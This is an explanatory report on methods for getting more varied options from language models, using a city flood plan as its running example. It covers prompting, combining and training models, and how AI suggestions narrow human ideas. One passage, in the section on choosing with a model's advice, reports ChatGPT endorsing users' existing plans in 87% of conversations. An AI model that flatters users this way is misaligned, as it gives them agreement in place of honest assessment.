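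Misaki and Akiba tested this on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests for names, stories, opinions, recommendations and the like. They collected eight answers to each request from the model DeepSeek-R1 and counted how many were really different. They got 4.70 different answers on average when they simply asked for a diverse answer, and 6.19 when they used the random string. A usefulness score also rose, from 5.17 to 5.92. On creative tasks, the models often built a template and used the string to fill in each part, much as a planner might draw one value from each column of a grid.

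The random-string method needs a model that can do the arithmetic. Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail, and that a model may use only the string's first character, which is often the same. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a test on Qwen3-8B, which is about that size. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 18 different shades normally and 16 with the random string. Variety rose on three of four larger sets of tasks, but the quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 0.46. The paper promotes a rival method, and a test of one small model can't establish how the random string affects large ones.

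A planner who already has a grid can skip the string and roll dice to choose the values. This removes the model's influence over the choice, and the pair check can reject bad combinations before they reach the model.

Paraphrasing the request is even simpler. In the NoveltyBench test, it raised the number of different answers from 4.70 to 5.63, more than 60% of the gain from the random string. That is a good reason to use several wordings even when nobody suspects that the first one is biased. Paraphrasing is different from changing the problem. In IDEAFix, surprising or negative adjectives in a brief made the ideas more novel but the lists less varied, and a city can't replace its flood problem with a different one to get more novel answers.

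Changing the language a model reasons in may also help. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that pooling answers reached by reasoning in several languages widened the range further and covered more cultural knowledge and values. Reasoning in Dutch or Japanese might bring out different flood measures, but their result doesn't show that it would. A city with someone to check the translation could test this inexpensively.

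### How far the evidence reaches policy

The best results for personas and list-and-revise prompts come from tests on fitness products. Researchers have tested verbalized sampling mainly on creative writing and questions with known answers. They have tested random strings on short open-ended requests, coin flips and games of rock-paper-scissors. IDEAFix includes strategies and procedures, but software did all the scoring.

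Two studies of real policy subjects are less encouraging. The list-and-revise prompt did little to change models' final climate recommendations, although Peter and colleagues scored only the last sentence, not the revised list. Spangher and colleagues told GPT-5 to write as various interested groups, but this made its claims match real comments only slightly more often. A persona such as a dairy farmer may therefore vary a model's list without showing what such people want, so it doesn't replace asking the farmers upstream.

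No study has measured how many more workable policy options these methods produce. A city that uses them should also run some sessions without them to measure the gain on its own question.

### A procedure for the flood plan

The procedure below combines the methods with the best evidence. It assumes the planners have already drawn their grid and kept it out of the prompts. The combination is untested, and so are the numbers of sessions, which planners could reduce for a smaller decision.

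1. **Write four versions of the question** with the same facts and limits. Leave out last year's plan and any hint of what the council prefers.
2. **Run ten plain sessions.** Use the first version of the question and ask for ten options, with no persona and no revision. Start each session fresh and switch off any feature that carries information over from earlier chats.
3. **Draw 40 ordinary personas at random**, for instance from a public collection or a list of occupations. Use each in one fresh session, with ten sessions for each version of the question. Choosing the personas by hand would tend to bring in the planners' own idea of who has something to say about floods.
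4. **Ask for titles first.** A prompt might read:

> Answer as a dairy farmer who sometimes shows tourists around the farm. What could the city do so that floods harm fewer people and buildings? First write ten options as short titles. Then compare the titles, and replace any that rely on the same approach, source of money or legal power as another. Show both sets of titles. Finally, describe each revised option in two sentences, saying what the city would do and when, who would pay, and what legal power it would use.

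5. **Label and merge the options.** Two people place each option on the grid without knowing which session it came from. They merge options with the same configuration, but note any differences in location or design. Options that fit no value go on a separate list.
6. **Search outside what has come up.** In five more sessions, tell the model which broad approaches, payers and legal instruments the pool already covers, and ask for options that use none of them. Name categories instead of finished options, since examples may pull the model back towards them.
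7. **Check the results.** Apply the pair check to everything, then have people who know the river, the budget and the law read what survives.

This prompt differs from the tested one in two ways. It leaves out the request for bolder ideas, because a planner has more use for different options than for daring ones. It also adds instructions on what should differ. Both changes seem sensible, but a team could run a few sessions with the original wording and compare the results.

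The 55 sessions produce about 550 developed options. Labelling them at a minute each takes each person about nine hours. A language model could label them first, but people should check a sample of its labels and every option it can't place.

To measure the gain, planners should compare the ten plain sessions with the ten persona sessions that used the same version of the question. Suppose the plain sessions yield 18 different configurations, all workable, and the persona sessions yield 34, of which 15 fail the pair check. The count of workable configurations has then risen by only one, to 19, and the planners have had much more to read. If only four of the 34 fail, the count has risen to 30, and the extra work looks worthwhile. The planners should also list which configurations appear only in the persona sessions, because two sets of similar size can contain different plans.

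The hardest part is recognising an old option under a new name, because a model asked for something different may change only the wording. Embeddings may not catch this. In the fitness experiment, when the researchers combined personas with the list-and-revise prompt, one embedding measure counted all 990 of GPT-4o's ideas as distinct concepts. By category, the same ideas fell into 264 combinations. That count may be too low, since two products in one combination can still differ, but the embedding measure was no help in spotting repetition because it found none.

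The grid gives planners a better test. This table shows four invented titles before and after revision, with their configurations in brackets.

| First title | Revised title | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Build a wall along the quays (walls, city budget, city land, 5 years) | Create a guardian promenade (walls, city budget, city land, 5 years) | Only the name |
| Dig ponds in city parks (ponds, city budget, city land, 20 years) | Pay homeowners to turn lawns into ponds (ponds, city budget, agreements, 20 years) | The legal instrument |
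| Raise the embankment (walls, national grant, city land, 5 years) | Sign contracts to buy homes if the river reaches a set level (moving homes, city budget, agreements, trigger) | All four dimensions |
| Restore the city's wetland upstream (storage, national grant, city land, 20 years) | Make upstream farmers build reservoirs under city rules (storage, national grant, building rules, 20 years) | The legal instrument, but the city's rules don't apply there |

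The revision adds only two workable plans, although all four of its titles look new. The promenade is still the quay wall, and the reservoir rule fails the pair check. The revision also drops the ponds in city parks, the embankment and the wetland, which were all workable. The first list has four workable plans and the revised list has three, but together they have six, which is why the prompt has the model show both sets of titles.

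When planners can't tell from the titles whether two options differ, they can ask what the city would have to do differently for each. Two titles describe the same option if the same department would sign the same kind of contract, spend from the same budget and build on the same land. Options that sound similar are still separate if one requires a vote on a new charge and the other requires a landowner's consent.

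## Choosing, combining or retraining models

A planner who has improved the prompt can also change the model. Anyone can ask several models the same question. An organisation that runs open-weight models, whose files are free to download, can have two of them write an answer together. A developer can train a model to give a wider range of answers.

### Putting the question to several models

Different companies' models often give similar answers, so a second model may add little. Terwiesch and colleagues tested how much combining models widens the range of ideas for products to sell to college students for under $50. They collected 2,000 ideas from each of four models, drew 25 from each to make a mixed set of 100, and compared it with sets of 100 from single models and from people. They scored each set by the average distance in meaning between two ideas.

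| Source of the 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| People | 0.773 |
| Four models mixed | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 |

The mixed set scored only 0.007 higher than the best single model, which is within the margin of error, but almost 0.03 higher than the average of the four. Mixing therefore mostly helps users who don't know which model has the widest range. Relying on a single model loses much more range if that model is a narrow one, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 0.495 and proposed a disproportionate number of desk organisers. The models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so their ranking can't be used to compare current ones.

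In about a quarter of the pairs in the mixed set, both ideas came from the same model. The scores imply that two ideas from different models were about 0.77 apart on average, so adding more models of this kind would barely raise the mixed set's score. The average also doesn't show whether the set contained ideas that no single model would have produced, which matters more to a planner.

The benefit of a second model for finding a particular option depends on how often each model proposes that option. Suppose a planner has time for twenty sessions and could run them all on model A or split them equally between A and B.

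| Sessions in which A proposes the option | Sessions in which B proposes it | Chance of seeing it in 20 sessions of A | Chance in 10 sessions of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 33% | 91% |
| 2% | 2% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 2% | 88% | 72% |

A second model helps a great deal if it often proposes options that the first rarely proposes. If both miss the same options, the second adds nothing and can take up sessions that would have been more useful with the first.

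The company behind a model is a poor guide to which case applies. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models as simulated survey respondents. Models from the same company had an average agreement score of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for models from different companies. One large cluster contained models from every major company. The paper concludes that drawing simulated respondents from several models does little to average out their biases. This is a reason not to assume that models from three companies will give a planner three independent opinions, although the evidence comes from survey answers rather than proposed options.

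A short trial is a better guide to choosing a model. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that no model covered the most answers on every question, and that the most promising way to combine models was to use the best one for each question. That result assumed the best model was already known, so the paper also describes training a program to predict it. A planner could instead run five sessions with each of three models and place the options on the grid. The remaining sessions could go to the model that produced the most workable configurations and to any other model that added configurations the first one missed.

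Each model should write a whole list. When Terwiesch and colleagues took only one idea from each of many GPT-4o sessions, diversity fell sharply. The models should also work separately. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), models took turns adding scientific ideas to a chain, and each could read the others' ideas. A group of five models from different companies did worse than the strongest single model. The paper concludes that mixing companies isn't enough and that every contributor has to be capable, though fixation on earlier ideas may also have contributed to the result. If the models write separate lists, a weak model can't make a strong one's list worse, and the planner can discard the weak model's ideas.

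### Pairing a base model with a post-trained one

Base models give more varied answers than post-trained ones, but the answers are much worse. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using ten answers to each open-ended request. The base version of Llama-3-8B gave 8.13 different answers on average and scored 1.28 for quality, while the post-trained version gave 2.58 and scored 7.62.

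Their method, BACo, has the two versions write a single answer together. Both read the text so far and compute probabilities for the next token, and a simple rule decides which one supplies it:

P(next token) = w × P_base + (1 − w) × P_post-trained, where w is either 0 or 1.

The most successful rule works like this:

1. If the post-trained model's most likely token is punctuation or formatting, the post-trained model writes it.
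2. Otherwise, if no token has a probability above a threshold γ in the base model, the base model writes.
3. In all other cases, the post-trained model writes.

The two models can switch only between words. Suppose γ is 0.3 and the answer so far reads "To reduce flood damage, the city should". The base model gives "build" 25% and "buy" 12%, and spreads the rest over other words. No word reaches 30%, so the base model draws the next one, which might be "buy". After "buy riverside", the base model gives "homes" 80%, so the post-trained model draws the next word. The base model thus tends to choose the direction when many are plausible, and the post-trained model keeps the sentence coherent. Raising γ lets the base model write more of the words.

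Four expert judges compared BACo's answers with those of the post-trained model alone. On NoveltyBench, they found BACo's answers more varied in 79% of comparisons and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83 for the post-trained model. On requests from real chatbot conversations, they found BACo's answers more varied in 64% of comparisons and rated their quality at 3.83, against 3.44. The higher quality ratings are surprising, because an automatic scorer had rated the quality of the two almost equally. The judges agreed with one another only weakly about variety.

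Wang and colleagues also ran a larger pair of models on the Artificial Hivemind questions. With BACo, 15% of pairs of answers to the same question had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% for the best ordinary sampling setting at the same quality. A cutoff of 0.6 may miss some real variety, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that at least a fifth of answer pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8.

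The pair has to include a base model. When Wang and colleagues combined two post-trained models in the same way, the pair scored 0.014 on a joint measure of variety and quality, compared with 0.200 for one post-trained model alone and 0.474 for BACo.

For a planner, the main drawback is that the base model does most of its writing at the start of an answer. Wang and colleagues warn that the method may therefore suit lists less well. In a list of ten flood options, the first might vary from session to session while the rest stay close to the post-trained model's usual answers. Asking for one option per session would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it. At high values of γ, answers sometimes stop too early and the software has to start again. Base models also lack the safety training that post-training provides, and Wang and colleagues say they designed the method for open-ended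 writing rather than high-stakes uses.

BACo did better than paraphrasing the prompt or asking for several answers in one conversation. The comparison didn't include ordinary personas or the list-and-revise prompt, and neither requires running a second model, so an organisation should try those first.

### Training on rare but good answers

Jiang and colleagues concluded from their Artificial Hivemind study that more general solutions would have to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the evidence doesn't support this, since changing the prompt reliably raised diversity. Training would still help people who never think to ask for variety, because it changes what a model does by default.

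One approach is to alter preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Training makes the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers usually choose the answer with the highest score and reject the one with the lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the same training but pick the pairs differently. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

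1. The model writes many answers to a prompt.
2. A reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, scores each one.
3. Answers near the top score form one group and answers near the bottom form another. A setting ρ fixes how near, as a share of the range between the highest and lowest scores.
4. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the chosen one, and the least unusual answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

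An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare among the answers, or if another language model judges it unusual. The table shows how this would work on invented flood answers with ρ at 25%. Scores run from 2 to 10, so the top group starts at 8 and the bottom group ends at 4.

| Answer | Score | Probability | Usual method | DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
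| Build a wall along the quays | 10 | 40% | Chosen | |
| Pay farmers upstream to store water | 9 | 6% | | |
| Buy riverside homes from willing owners | 8 | 2% | | Chosen |
| Put up signs about flooding | 6 | 15% | | |
| Build more walls somewhere | 4 | 25% | | Rejected |
| Stop the rain | 2 | 1% | Rejected | |

The usual method trains the model to propose the quay wall even more often, while DivPO trains it to propose the buy-out and avoid vague suggestions about walls.

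Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on a small Llama model. In one task, the model generated a person's first name, birthplace and job 10,000 times. After ordinary preference training, the number of different values, averaged over the three attributes, was 8.5% of the number of valid answers. With DivPO it was 54.1%, with no loss of quality. For GPT-4o it was 1.2%. In another task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than those from ordinary preference training, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. A higher ρ generally gave more variety and lower quality, so a developer can choose the balance.

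Names and single words are easier to vary than plans. A model could count as diverse just by using rare words, such as calling the quay wall a "guardian promenade", while still proposing the same plan. The reward model can also limit variety. If it shares people's preference for familiar answers, it may give the buy-out a 7, which is too low for DivPO ever to choose it.

### Learning from many answers to the same question

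Most post-training examples pair a request with one good answer, so a model learns little about other good answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) instead train a base model on many answers to the same request. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey responses, poems in a particular form and random draws.

Most training examples contain a description of the task followed by several answers in random order. The model learns only from predicting the answers, not the description. When it predicts the first answer, any of the many valid ones could come next, so it does best by spreading its probability over all of them in proportion to how common they are. On later answers, it learns to adjust to the ones that came before. A fifth of the training examples leave out the description, so the model has to work out the task from the answers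 alone.

Sorensen and colleagues tested breadth by giving three families of models 22 new tasks whose answers a program could check. The table shows how many different valid answers each kind of model gave in 100 tries, averaged over the families.

| | Description only | Three examples only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary post-trained model | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
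| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

Spectrum Tuning helps most when the user gives no examples, which is usually the case when someone asks for flood options. With three examples, a base model without further training performs almost as well. An organisation with open-weight models could use this approach to avoid the expense of tuning, though the examples might also steer the options.

On standard tests of general ability, the tuned models usually did worse than ordinary post-trained models and about as well as their base models. On one set of open-ended chat requests, they gave more answers that were both usable and different from one another than either of the other two kinds, but on another set they did no better than the base model. Many requests in the second set had conditions such as "in five words", which the tuned models often ignored. A planner who asks for two sentences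 on each option, covering who pays and under what legal power, would probably have the same trouble.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* shows how many human answers such training may need. It measures the probability that two answers to the same question match, which is the sum of the squared shares of the answers, and divides the model's figure by people's:

R = Σ q_i² / Σ p_i².

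Here q_i is the model's share for answer i and p_i is people's share. An R of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. Four small models answered questions from three large opinion surveys, and three of the models started with a typical R between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on about 3,000 human answers, all four had an R within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer answers could make R worse, as when one model's R rose to 2.22 on an American survey before it recovered. The experiments did not measure how the training affected the models' other abilities.

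Few cities could collect 3,000 people's flood plans. Even if they could, a model that matched those plans perfectly would omit the same options people do. For example, a model that exactly matched the students Gettys studied would rarely propose better transit services.

### Giving a model numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA, a method that trains a model to answer the same request in several ways. The software adds an instruction such as "You are role 3" before the request. Training rewards each role for answers unlike the others', but nobody decides in advance that role 3, for example, should favour engineering.

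For every training prompt, the model writes six answers, one in each role. A reward model scores them against a threshold based on five answers that the original model gave to the same prompt. An answer below the threshold earns nothing for being different. One that passes earns a reward based on its distance from the most similar of the other five:

d_i = min over j ≠ i of (1 − cos(e_i, e_j)) / 2,

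where e_i is the embedding of answer i. If three roles propose flood walls and one proposes buying homes, the walls earn almost nothing for variety and the buy-out earns a lot. Using the nearest answer instead of the average prevents one eccentric answer from making the whole group look varied. The model also earns points for quality and loses them for excessive length, switching languages or mentioning its role.

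The paper tested the method mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The table measures variety by the Vendi score, which is the effective number of different answers. Each benchmark has its own quality scale.

| Task | Variety before | Variety after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench requests | 2.36 | 4.19 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
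| The same, with written reasoning | 2.67 | 7.63 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses | 1.91 | 4.91 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Ideas for future research papers | 1.94 | 2.10 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

The largest gain in variety on NoveltyBench came with a large loss of quality. The method barely helped with ideas for research papers, which had to build on earlier work, much as a plan has to fit existing laws and budgets.

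After training for variety, the model's average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% when it answered without written reasoning. More than four-fifths of that rise came from two multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show that the training makes a model better at everything. With written reasoning, the average rose by only one percentage point, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

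The paper's example shows how the roles can introduce a new kind of repetition. Asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. A planner who asks for barriers could likewise get six that have different names but are similar.

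A user who leaves out the role gets the model's usual single answer. This suits an office that wants variety when drawing up options but consistent answers when looking up a regulation.

### Matching stated proportions

Arabi and colleagues tackle the model that can describe a distribution but fails to follow it. In training, the model answers the same prompt 64 times. Each answer x earns

A = 2 × (target share of x − share of x among the other 63 answers).

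Suppose the target is 20% for each of the flood grid's five physical approaches. If 42 of the other 63 answers are walls, another wall scores 2 × (0.20 − 0.67) = −0.93. An answer that involves moving homes scores +0.40 if none of the others does. Training then makes walls less likely and moving homes more likely.

For the coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, training reduced the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%. On kinds of distribution not used in training, the typical error fell by 36%, with almost no change in general knowledge. Training directly on the correct probabilities reduced the error slightly less, and it lowered the model's scores by 10 percentage points on a knowledge test and 23 on following instructions. When Arabi and colleagues used their own method on survey opinions and draws from an urn, the error on similar prompts fell by 80% to 92%, and the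 knowledge score fell by 2.1 points.

The method needs a complete list of possible answers and a target share for each, so it can't yet widen a list of free-text options.

### Use in planning and in public models

None of these experiments on pairing or training models involved asking a model for a plan or a policy. Some used survey questions on political and social values, but the researchers supplied the possible answers. ClimateGPT's developers trained it to specialize in climate, not to offer a wider range of options.

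Sorensen and colleagues have released their tuned models for anyone to download. There is no good evidence that any widely used chatbot relies on these training methods. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build post-training data, lists DivPO and Spectrum Tuning among the remedies for mode collapse, but that doesn't show that companies use them. Most of the researchers who developed DivPO worked at Meta, but that doesn't show that Meta's products use it either.

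If a supplier claims that a new model offers a wider range of options, planners can run their own question in twenty sessions with the new model and twenty with their current one. They should use the personas and list-and-revise prompt with both models, then compare the workable configurations. If the new model gives a wider range only with plain prompts, planners may be able to get the same range by using a better prompt with their current model.

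## How a model's list changes the options people consider

Planners rarely adopt a model's list unchanged. They argue about it and add their own ideas. A narrow list does more harm if it also narrows the ideas they add, and less if it reminds them of options they would have forgotten.

### Sketching with an image generator

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, 60 people with some visual design experience had 20 minutes to sketch characters for a kind, intelligent chatbot. They all saw the same example, a square-faced robot with 14 features that the researchers later looked for in the sketches. A third had no other help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney.

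The study's estimates imply that a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the robot's features when people worked unaided, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. Midjourney made people copy more, but hardly more than image search did. A planner who looks up other cities' flood plans may face much the same risk as one who asks a model. People with Midjourney also seemed to produce fewer and less varied sketches, but the evidence for this is weaker, and they spent some of their 20 minutes writing prompts.

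Some participants shifted their fixation from the robot to something else, which the researchers call fixation displacement. One typed "goddess" into Midjourney and then drew three similar faces that closely resembled its images. Counting robot features would not detect this, because the faces had little in common with the robot. Planners could make the same mistake by dropping last year's embankment and then proposing five versions of the model's rain garden. A check for fixation therefore needs to compare the group's ideas with the model's list as well as with last year's plan.

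Seeing a model's list of ideas doesn't necessarily make people more original. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), people who received a model's list of unusual uses for objects scored slightly lower on originality than the other groups.

### Varied lists that resemble one another

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, tested whether a chatbot narrows each person's ideas or makes different people's ideas more alike. They analysed the work of 33 people, who had eight minutes for each of four tasks, such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with. Each person used ChatGPT for two tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down", for the other two.

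| | ChatGPT | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ideas | 8.39 | 7.32 |
| Average number of categories | 8.58 | 6.77 |
| Distance from the person's own average idea | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Distance from the average of everyone's ideas | 0.24 | 0.28 |

People had more ideas, in more categories, with ChatGPT than with the cards, and each person's ideas were about as varied. But different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT (p = 0.038). Most participants pasted the task's wording into ChatGPT, so they probably received similar suggestions.

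A model's suggestions can narrow the range of options a group considers without making any one person's list less varied. Suppose ten planners each list six options, four that everybody lists and two that nobody else has. Together they have 24 different options. If each planner replaces one personal option with the same suggestion from a model, every list still has six options and may be just as varied, but the group now has only 15 different options, a loss that no planner could notice from their own list.

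The experiment is small, and nobody in it worked without a tool. The cards may have made people's ideas more varied than usual, which would exaggerate ChatGPT's effect. The number of ideas that only one person had did not clearly differ between ChatGPT and the cards, so ChatGPT may have drawn people towards common ideas without removing many rare ones.

Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar pattern in fiction. According to *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026), writers with access to AI-generated ideas produced stories that judges found more creative, but the stories were more alike. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment and earlier work by Meincke and others as evidence that wide use of AI narrows the range of solutions an industry explores.

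One large experiment suggests the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants proposed unusual uses for objects after seeing examples from people or from AI, and their answers became examples for later participants. Another version of the paper, *How AI Ideas Affect Human Ideas* (2024), reports that seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more diverse but didn't make individual ideas more creative. Participants read the examples but didn't use a chatbot. The results may differ because the examples added new material to the pool of ideas, while Anderson's participants all asked the same source the same question.

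### Choosing with a model's advice

AI advice had no clear effect in an experiment where people could already see every choice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. The study had 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. On average, people gave £25.80 after discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after discussing it with another participant, and £30.40 without advice.

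None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect. The difference between ChatGPT's advice and no advice has a margin of error of almost £6, so the true effect could be anything from a £10 reduction to a £1 increase.

ChatGPT supported people's existing plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. When asked directly how it would split the money, ChatGPT gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37, almost the same as human advisers' suggestions. A planner who tells a model which option the council favours may therefore get arguments for that option.

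Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) compared advice with delegation in *The Basic B**** Effect*. They asked 348 people to choose 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, and did the same with books and podcasts. Some people saw the items in random order, and others in an order chosen by ChatGPT, with or without information about the person. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's choices were.

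Letting an AI agent choose made a much larger difference. The table compares agents' choices with people's own, in standard deviations. The personalised agent had a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations.

| | How unusual the choices were | Spread over topics | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic agent | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalised agent | +0.74 | 0.0 | −0.18 |

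The generic agent chose varied but very popular items. Since it knew nothing about the person, it probably chose much the same items for everybody. The personalised agent chose more unusual items, but they were closer to one another in meaning.

In a second study, agents chose between Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. Both the generic and the personalised agents preferred popular pages, so personalisation doesn't always make choices more unusual. But the personalised agent again narrowed each user's range of topics more than the generic one did. A city that gives a model all its past plans might get options that differ from other cities' but stay close to what the city has always done. This is a guess based on studies of films and Facebook pages, and a city could test it by running sessions with and without the old plans.

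### Several advisers that agree

When several AI advisers agree, people tend to follow them even if the advice is wrong. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people each make 50 yes-or-no predictions about incomes, reoffending or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models that were right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote explanations for their predictions.

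Three advisers improved accuracy more than one did for incomes (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (typically 68% against 64%), but not clearly for reoffending. Five advisers did not do significantly better than one in any task. The next table shows how people responded when three advisers all agreed and when they split two to one.

| | Changed their answer to match the majority: all agreed | Split | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong: all agreed | Split |
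|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

People were much more likely to stick with a correct answer when a single adviser dissented. The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways, for example by being easier. Still, the result suggests that if planners consult three language models about a flood plan and all three recommend a wall, the planners may find that agreement hard to resist. The agreement is weak evidence that a wall is best, because models share so many habits.

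### How these results can all hold

The results make more sense if we separate finding options from choosing among them. The people using Midjourney and ChatGPT to develop ideas were still looking for ideas, and they borrowed what they saw. The donors and film viewers could see all their options, and most of them probably had an intention or a taste before they received help. The people predicting incomes could also see both possible answers, but they were unsure which was correct, so unanimous advisers often persuaded them.

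Planners drawing up a flood plan are much like the people sketching characters, because many options haven't been suggested yet. When they rank the finished list, they are more like the people predicting incomes, because they don't know which plan will work best. So a model's list could affect them at both stages, although neither experiment involved plans.

It is less clear whether a model narrows the ideas of a single person. Midjourney seemed to in one study, but ChatGPT didn't in another. Several differences between the studies may explain this. A picture supplies details that a written suggestion leaves open, and the Midjourney users had also seen an example robot. The comparison group had no help in one study and used cards in the other.

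### When many offices place the same bet

A model's familiar suggestions can help an office even if they reduce the variety of ideas across all offices. A small town that has never thought of storing water upstream benefits from finding the idea in a model's list, even if a hundred other towns get the same suggestion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes a similar trade-off in ideas for a circular economy, in which people reuse materials instead of discarding them. Evaluators often rated ideas from one person working with AI above ideas from a human crowd for quality and for financial and environmental value. But they rated the crowd's ideas higher on novelty, and most of the unusual ideas came from people working without AI.

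Suppose 20 cities each adopt a flood plan that has a 10% chance of failing. On average two plans fail, whether the cities choose the same plan or different ones. If the causes of failure are unrelated, the chance that ten or more fail is less than one in 100,000. But if all 20 buy the same floodgate, and the 10% risk comes from a hidden fault that would disable every gate, there is a 10% chance that all 20 plans fail. Each city's risk is the same in both cases, but a national emergency fund is far more likely to have to cover many failures at once when the fault is shared. Real cities would be somewhere in between, because two cities can both build walls without sharing a design, a contractor or a river.

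The cities also learn less from one another if they all do the same thing. If each of the 20 cities has an independent 5% chance of trying conditional contracts to buy homes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will try them, which would let the others see how the contracts work. If a shared model leads every city to overlook the contracts, that chance falls to almost zero.

Almirall and Tucci studied this kind of loss in a simulation of 100 firms. Each firm makes 48 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each depends on some of the others. A firm first looks for a single change that improves its results. When it can't find one, it learns from other firms.

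The simulation compares several ways for firms to learn. In one, a firm copies part of the most successful firm among ten neighbours. In another, firms share a catalogue of practices that several leading firms have in common, and each firm tests up to ten of them against its own situation and adopts the best. Over the second half of the simulation, the measure of diversity fell by 0.140 when firms copied the best neighbour and by 0.060 when they used the catalogue. Starting with very similar firms lowered the best result any firm found, and this loss was about 13 times as large as the loss from filling the catalogue with practices from random firms instead of leading ones.

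The simulation also shows why popularity can be a poor guide after conditions change. When Almirall and Tucci redrew the value of every decision halfway through, fewer than one in twelve practices dropped out of the catalogue, but the differences in how well the practices suited a particular firm shrank by more than 40%. Firms therefore gained less from comparing them.

Several assumptions limit what planners can take from this simulation. It contains no AI, and Almirall and Tucci offer AI only as an illustration. All firms face the same set of payoffs, while cities have different rivers and budgets. A firm can calculate exactly how a practice would work for it before adopting it, which no city can do with a flood plan. The firms don't compete, close down or react to one another. The two ways of learning also differ in several respects, so the simulation can't separate the benefit of the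 shared catalogue from that of local judgement.

Even so, it is a reason to test familiar options locally rather than ban them. A region could also compare its cities' lists before the cities commit money, and ask whether one of them would try something different. The region might have to share the cost, because that city would bear the risk while its neighbours learned from the result.

### Whether people should list options first

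An obvious safeguard is for people to write their own lists before they see the model's. To test this order, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to find arguments for a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. A randomly chosen half used GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to write at least three arguments alone first.

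| | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ideas | 3.87 | 5.57 |
| Similarity to GPT-4's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in their own creativity (1–7) | 4.63 | 5.30 |

The difference in similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the difference in the number of ideas falls just short (p = 0.063). The ideas within each person's list were no more varied in one group than in the other.

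The similarity result is weaker than it looks. People who write three ideas before they see any from a model can't have copied those three, so the procedure itself creates some of the difference. The similarity score tends to rise with the number of GPT-4's ideas a person has seen, even if each one overlaps only slightly. The people who started alone also spent about 24% longer on the task. The results don't show whether they produced a wider range of ideas as a group, which an office pooling its planners' lists would want to know.

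Anderson and colleagues found no benefit from writing down some ideas before turning to ChatGPT. The roughly two-thirds of participants who did this produced no more ideas, and no more distinctive ones, than those who started with ChatGPT. But participants chose the order themselves. If people who found the task easy tended to start alone and those who struggled went straight to ChatGPT, that could have hidden or distorted an effect.

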